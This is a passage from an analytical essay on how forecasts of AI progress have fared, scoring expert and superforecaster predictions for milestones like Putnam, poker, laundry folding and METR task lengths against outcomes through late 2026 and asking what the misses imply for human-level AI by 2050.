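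A doubling of speed, which is roughly what METR reported, would therefore close only about half the gap. Closing the rest depends on the acceleration continuing. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle in the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. LEAP's experts may already have allowed for some acceleration, in which case this disagreement explains less of the gap than the calculation suggests.

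Forecasters also disagree about how far benchmark results carry over to real work. LEAP's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, 20 years before the panel's median date for AGI. The typical expert seems to think most of the difficulty lies beyond such tests. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes, as a reason for caution, that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

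Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, told The Guardian that AI would need many more practical skills to deal with the complexity of the real world, and that the world's inertia would delay its effects on society. Only the missing skills would delay AGI as LEAP defines it, because the definition requires a system to be available and good enough at whole occupations, but not widely adopted.

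In principle, this disagreement could also explain up to 20 years of the difference between the forecasts, but those would largely be the same years as in the previous calculation. If AI can do the research needed to fix its own weaknesses, its performance on real work will quickly get closer to its performance on benchmarks, but if it can't, many jobs may remain out of reach despite the benchmark trends and faster research. Adding up the years explained by each cause would therefore count some of them twice.

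Timing accounts for some of the remaining gap. LEAP's panel answered six months before METR published the study that helped move Lifland's date by about three years. LEAP's experts might not have reacted to it as strongly. Their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale, rose by only 0.2 points in the nine months to spring 2026.

The AI Futures Project also assumes no deliberate slowdown, an assumption that LEAP's question doesn't make. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. If companies or governments agreed to a long pause, AGI could arrive years after 2027 even if the AI Futures Project is right about how fast the technology could advance.

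## How dated forecasts of AI milestones have turned out

It is too early to score forecasts for 2050, but researchers and forecasters have also predicted dates for nearer milestones, from winning at poker to folding laundry, and many of those dates have passed. On the whole, AI mastered language, code and mathematics sooner than they predicted, but had not mastered some games and physical tasks by the dates they predicted.

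### How to score an even-chance year

If a forecaster is well calibrated, then over many events, about half should happen before the year by which the forecaster gave them a 50% chance. With twenty unrelated events, there is only about a 4% chance that fewer than six or more than fourteen will come early. If seventeen do, the forecaster has probably been dating events too late in general, even if each date looked reasonable.

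Forecasts that are too early about as often as too late don't prove skill, since someone who knew nothing could produce them by guessing the same middle year for every milestone. A skilled forecaster also gets the order of the milestones roughly right and gives ranges that usually contain the actual date.

Scoring forecasts too early can make them look too late. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster gives each of ten events an even chance of happening by 2030, and two have happened by 2025. Those two count as errors on the late side. The other eight might not happen until 2040, but they can't be counted as errors yet, so both of the forecasts scored so far look too late. A fairer test is whether about half of the events happened by their even-chance year, counting only events whose year has passed. Another is whether no more than about one event in ten happened before the year by which the forecaster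 gave it a 10% chance.

### Two panels and one list of milestones

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded machine-learning researchers' forecasts for the same 32 milestones in the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI surveys. For each milestone, he compared the median year by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of reaching it with the year in which he and other judges thought AI had done so.

The 2016 panel did well. Alexander counted six milestones that the panel had dated too early and six too late, and it was exactly right about poker (2019) and high-school history essays (2023). Only one result fell outside the panel's 90% range. The researchers had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by the time of Alexander's count, but it had not.

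This balance is less exact than it looks. By the dates in Alexander's own table, the panel was too early on eight milestones, one of them by only half a year. The result also depends on which dates are used. Alexander used the median answers, whereas *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives dates from the averaged curves, which put the history essay at about 2026 rather than 2023. At least eight milestones came sooner than the averaged forecast, and four had not been reached by mid-2023 even though their forecast dates had passed. The panel was still fairly close, but its dates tended to be too late.

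The 2022 panel did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones by 2023, all earlier than the panel had predicted. The panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. AI had reached some of them before the survey began. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series champion, yet the panel expected AI to play at that level in 2027. It also expected AI to sort unfamiliar images into classes and write simple Python programs in 2025, but AI had done both in 2021.

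Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about things already done, and so interpreted the questions as asking for something harder. Alexander checked this against five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. That explanation could not apply to these milestones, because they had not yet been reached, but the panel had still expected them to take four to ten years. The panel also predicted the order of milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon the researchers expected a milestone and how soon it came.

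The nine-out-of-nine result is still weaker evidence than it sounds, because Alexander graded the panel in 2023, before any of its forecast dates had arrived. The earliest was 2024, for Angry Birds, so any milestone already reached had to be earlier than forecast. A better test uses the years by which the panel gave each milestone a 10% chance of being reached. If the panel had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have arrived before those years, but eight already had. The chance of eight or more doing so would be about 1% if the milestones were unrelated.

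Alexander also found that the median milestone's forecast date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. It would have moved six years if the researchers had kept placing each milestone the same number of years ahead, as under Platt's law, and not at all if their views had stayed the same. The mean moved only one year later, because three of the most distant dates moved much earlier: publishable theorems by 29 years, the Putnam mathematics competition by 24 and bestselling novels by 14.

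Some slippage is reasonable. A researcher who expected a robot to fold laundry by 2021 had to give a later date once 2021 had passed. But the date for poker slipped eight years even though AI had already reached that milestone. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but not hopeless problem, whatever year it is.

The dates support him. Fifteen of the 32 medians from the 2016 survey are exactly 2026, ten years later, and sixteen of those from the 2022 survey are exactly 2027, five years later. Poker, laundry and the Putnam competition all got 2027, though they have little in common. If many respondents were rounding to five or ten years, the 2016 panel's good record was partly luck, because AI happened to achieve many of the listed tasks within the next several years.

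### Where the milestones stand in late 2026

The table updates ten milestones. The task dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys are Alexander's medians, and the 2023 dates come from averaged curves, so small differences between columns mean little. Grace and colleagues put all but six of the 39 tasks in the 2023 round within ten years, which the table shows as "by 2033". They report that the 2022 and 2023 dates for truck drivers and surgeons were later than the 2016 dates.

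| Milestone | 2016 date | 2022 date | 2023 date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker good enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | By 2033 | Reached in 2019 |
| High-school history essay with a high grade | 2023 | 2025 | By 2033 | Reached in 2023 |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | By 2033 | Reached in 2025, on the developer's own account |
| Routinely proving theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | Disputed |
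| Solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | Claimed in September 2026, unconfirmed |
| Fiction good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2046 | 2032 | By 2033 | No confirmed case |
| Beating the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | By 2033 | No confirmed win |
| Folding laundry like a clothing-shop employee | 2021 | 2027 | By 2033 | Disputed: robots fold clothes, but equal speed is unproven |
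| Truck driver's job | 2027 | After 2027 | After 2027 | Partly: driverless freight on some routes |
| Surgeon's job | 2053 | After 2053 | After 2053 | Not reached |

AI has outpaced the forecasts most in mathematics. The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, with a typical score close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human entrant scored 90. If the marking is sound, AI reached the milestone about 25 years earlier than the 2016 panel predicted.

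The case that AI has met the milestone of proving publishable theorems rests on papers from OpenAI. In October 2026 The Next Web reported, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, that many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI conceded that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even a checked proof doesn't show that the milestone has been met, because Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its premises but not that a top journal would want it. The survey also required the machine to work "routinely and autonomously" and to think of the theorems itself.

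The same unreleased model produced OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, waits at least two years after publication for mathematicians to accept a solution, so it cannot award the prize before late 2028. The survey asked only for a solution, however. If specialists uphold the claim, and if the model worked without human help, AI will have reached the milestone 24 years before the date forecast in the 2023 survey.

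AI may already be able to meet two of the late milestones, playing Angry Birds and writing a bestseller, without anyone having shown it. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year. No leading laboratory has much reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, so that milestone may be late because few people are trying. For the bestseller, the question was whether the writing would be good enough for the list, but which books reach the list also depends on publishers and on readers' loyalty to authors.

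The early dates failed more clearly for folding laundry. The survey asked about a robot that could fold clothes as well and as fast as the median shop employee, which is an easier standard than the one in Alexander's table, the best humans. Robots have folded clothes in many demonstrations, but five years after the date the 2016 panel forecast, no public trial has established that they can keep up with shop staff.

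AI is also behind on whole occupations, though most of the forecast dates for them have not yet arrived. The trucking company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, then put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. A driver's job also includes other roads, bad weather and securing the load. In surgery, a Johns Hopkins University robot carried out one stage of a gallbladder removal without human control in 2025, but on organs taken from dead pigs. The 2016 panel's dates, 2027 for truck driving and 2053 for surgery, could still prove about right or too early.

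### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of test scores are easier to grade than forecasts of milestones, because nobody has to judge whether an essay is good enough. In the XPT, a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters predicted how well AI would do by mid-2025 on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's own review of the tournament, experts had put the chance of the results AI reached at 21% for MATH, 25% for MMLU and 44% for QuALITY, while superforecasters had put it at 9%, 7% and 20%.

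One such surprise would mean little. If the three test results were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a chance of 0.21 × 0.25 × 0.44, or about 2%, of seeing all three, and the superforecasters' forecasts about 0.1%. But a better language model raises all three scores. If the scores were perfectly correlated, the chance of seeing all three results would equal that of the least likely one, which was 21% for the experts and 7% for the superforecasters. The true figures lie between these extremes. The superforecasters were clearly too cautious, but the experts' misses might have been partly bad luck.

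Another group of forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI, in the strong sense that covers every task, by 2030.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
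|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

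These forecasts were about right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, which is roughly what good calibration would produce. Some people answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, so part of the rise had already happened when they made their forecasts.

The single overestimate may be due to faulty benchmark problems rather than poor forecasting. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems on SWE-bench Verified, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only 84%. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty questions held the scores down.

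The same people were less accurate about events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Even practised forecasters seem to do less well on AI questions than on most others. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a formula that uses only how often an event has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula on AI, but by a margin only 70% as large as on all questions. The AI questions may just have been harder.

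### METR's task lengths

METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has the system attempt the same ones. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve and finds the length at which the system succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. A result of three hours refers to tasks that take a person three hours, though the system may finish them in minutes.

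LEAP's panelists forecast the 80% measure in spring 2026, when the record was an hour and a half. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the gain expected for the year had been reported within three weeks, though the model had presumably existed for some time before METR published the result.

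The panel's date for eight-hour tasks looks more likely to be wrong. Experts gave 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. METR found that its 50% measure doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and has doubled faster since. Even if the 80% measure doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts' date would be right only if progress slowed sharply, or if METR didn't have enough long tasks to measure it.

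### Forecasts that proved too early

Forecasters who expect fast progress have erred in the other direction, predicting advances too early. Elon Musk predicted, according to Gizmodo, that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, but no such system existed by then. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project reports that three of its staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 in the 2025 survey. Each did worst, however, on a question where they had expected faster progress than occurred (SWE-bench Verified for one, RE-Bench for the other two).

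There is also evidence that ordinary work is changing more gradually than the benchmark records suggest. In the MIT study *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 work tasks drawn from the US Department of Labor's list of occupations. People with experience of the work rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager would accept it without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, half were as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

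In the MIT data, success barely depended on how long the task takes a person. A task ten times as long lowered the logarithm of the odds of success by 0.27, which brings a 60% success rate down to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues ran the same calculation on METR's data, the fall was 1.08, enough to bring 60% down to 34%. When success falls this steeply with task length, a better model suddenly succeeds at tasks that earlier ones nearly always failed, whereas with the flatter MIT curve it gets slightly better at everything.

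The models still improved quickly. Between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. If that continues, they will succeed at 88% to 97% of such text-based tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues regard this as a fast scenario because computing power may not keep growing at the same rate.

Their figures also show why a doubling time can mislead. The length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in most of METR's estimates. But success fell so slowly as tasks got longer that a gain of about two percentage points was enough to double the length. At 80% success, the length never passed about five minutes, while METR later reported lengths of hours for software tasks.

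The study probably overstates what the models can do, because each task came with all the information needed and the answer had to fit into 700 words. An office worker often has to find the right file first, or ask colleagues what the client wants. Mertens and colleagues also left out purely physical work and any task where they expected AI to save less than a tenth of the time.

Steady improvement could have produced the results that surprised the 2022 panel. A milestone is met only when performance passes a threshold, so gradual gains go unnoticed until then, and a single new model can pass several thresholds at once. The five milestones that ChatGPT reached may have looked like a leap mainly because people were tracking thresholds.

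### What the misses imply for 2050

Researchers who dated the milestones too late may also have dated human-level AI too late, but the strength of this evidence depends partly on how many of their errors were independent. ChatGPT accounted for five of the 2022 panel's nine misses, and better language models were behind all three results in the XPT. If each pair of the nine errors had a correlation of 0.5, together they would provide as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent errors. The researchers may have made one large mistake about language models, which could be a poor basis for predicting errors in their forecasts about robots.

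The milestones are also easier than jobs. Suppose a job consists of twenty tasks a day and a machine does each correctly 95% of the time. If its errors are unrelated, it gets through a day without one only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Human workers make mistakes too, but they often notice them. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures are evidence that models are becoming useful faster than that, unless customers are paying mainly for help with parts of their jobs.

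Accurate forecasts over one year don't show who is right about 2050 either. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on the questions that came due. The AI Futures Project noted that the benchmark results would "naively" put AI on track for HLMI in 2030, the survey's median forecast. But the same results also fit later dates, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of whether AI can do whole jobs.

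The dates by which experts in the main surveys gave general ability an even chance are all still in the future. The closest test so far is the 2016 panel's estimate of a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2025. HLMI did not arrive by then, but a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance would still have thought its absence 70% likely. The result therefore favours the panel over that forecaster only slightly, by a ratio of 90 to 70.

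Alexander concluded in 2023 that the forecasts were poor but still better than nothing, and that people should plan for AI able to do anything humans can between 2033 and 2063, with room for error on both sides. He warned against citing the forecasts' unreliability as a reason to move the date only in the direction one already favoured. That is right if the errors are scattered, since they then justify only a wider range. But errors in forecasts about language, code and mathematics have mostly been in the same direction, which is a reason to move the middle of the range as well.

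How far to move the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depends on which milestone HLMI resembles. The 2016 panel expected the Putnam milestone to take 35 years, but it took about nine and a half, or 27% of the forecast. If HLMI also takes 27% of the 45 years the panel expected, it will arrive in 2028. The panel expected the laundry milestone to take five and a half years, but more than ten have passed and it still hasn't been met. Lengthening the HLMI forecast in the same proportion gives a date after 2100.

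HLMI in this strong sense requires AI to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest one. An early result in mathematics doesn't bring that date closer if robots are still learning to fold shirts. The popular claim is only about "many complex tasks", so milestones reached earlier than forecast are much better evidence that 2050 is too late a date for that claim than for HLMI.
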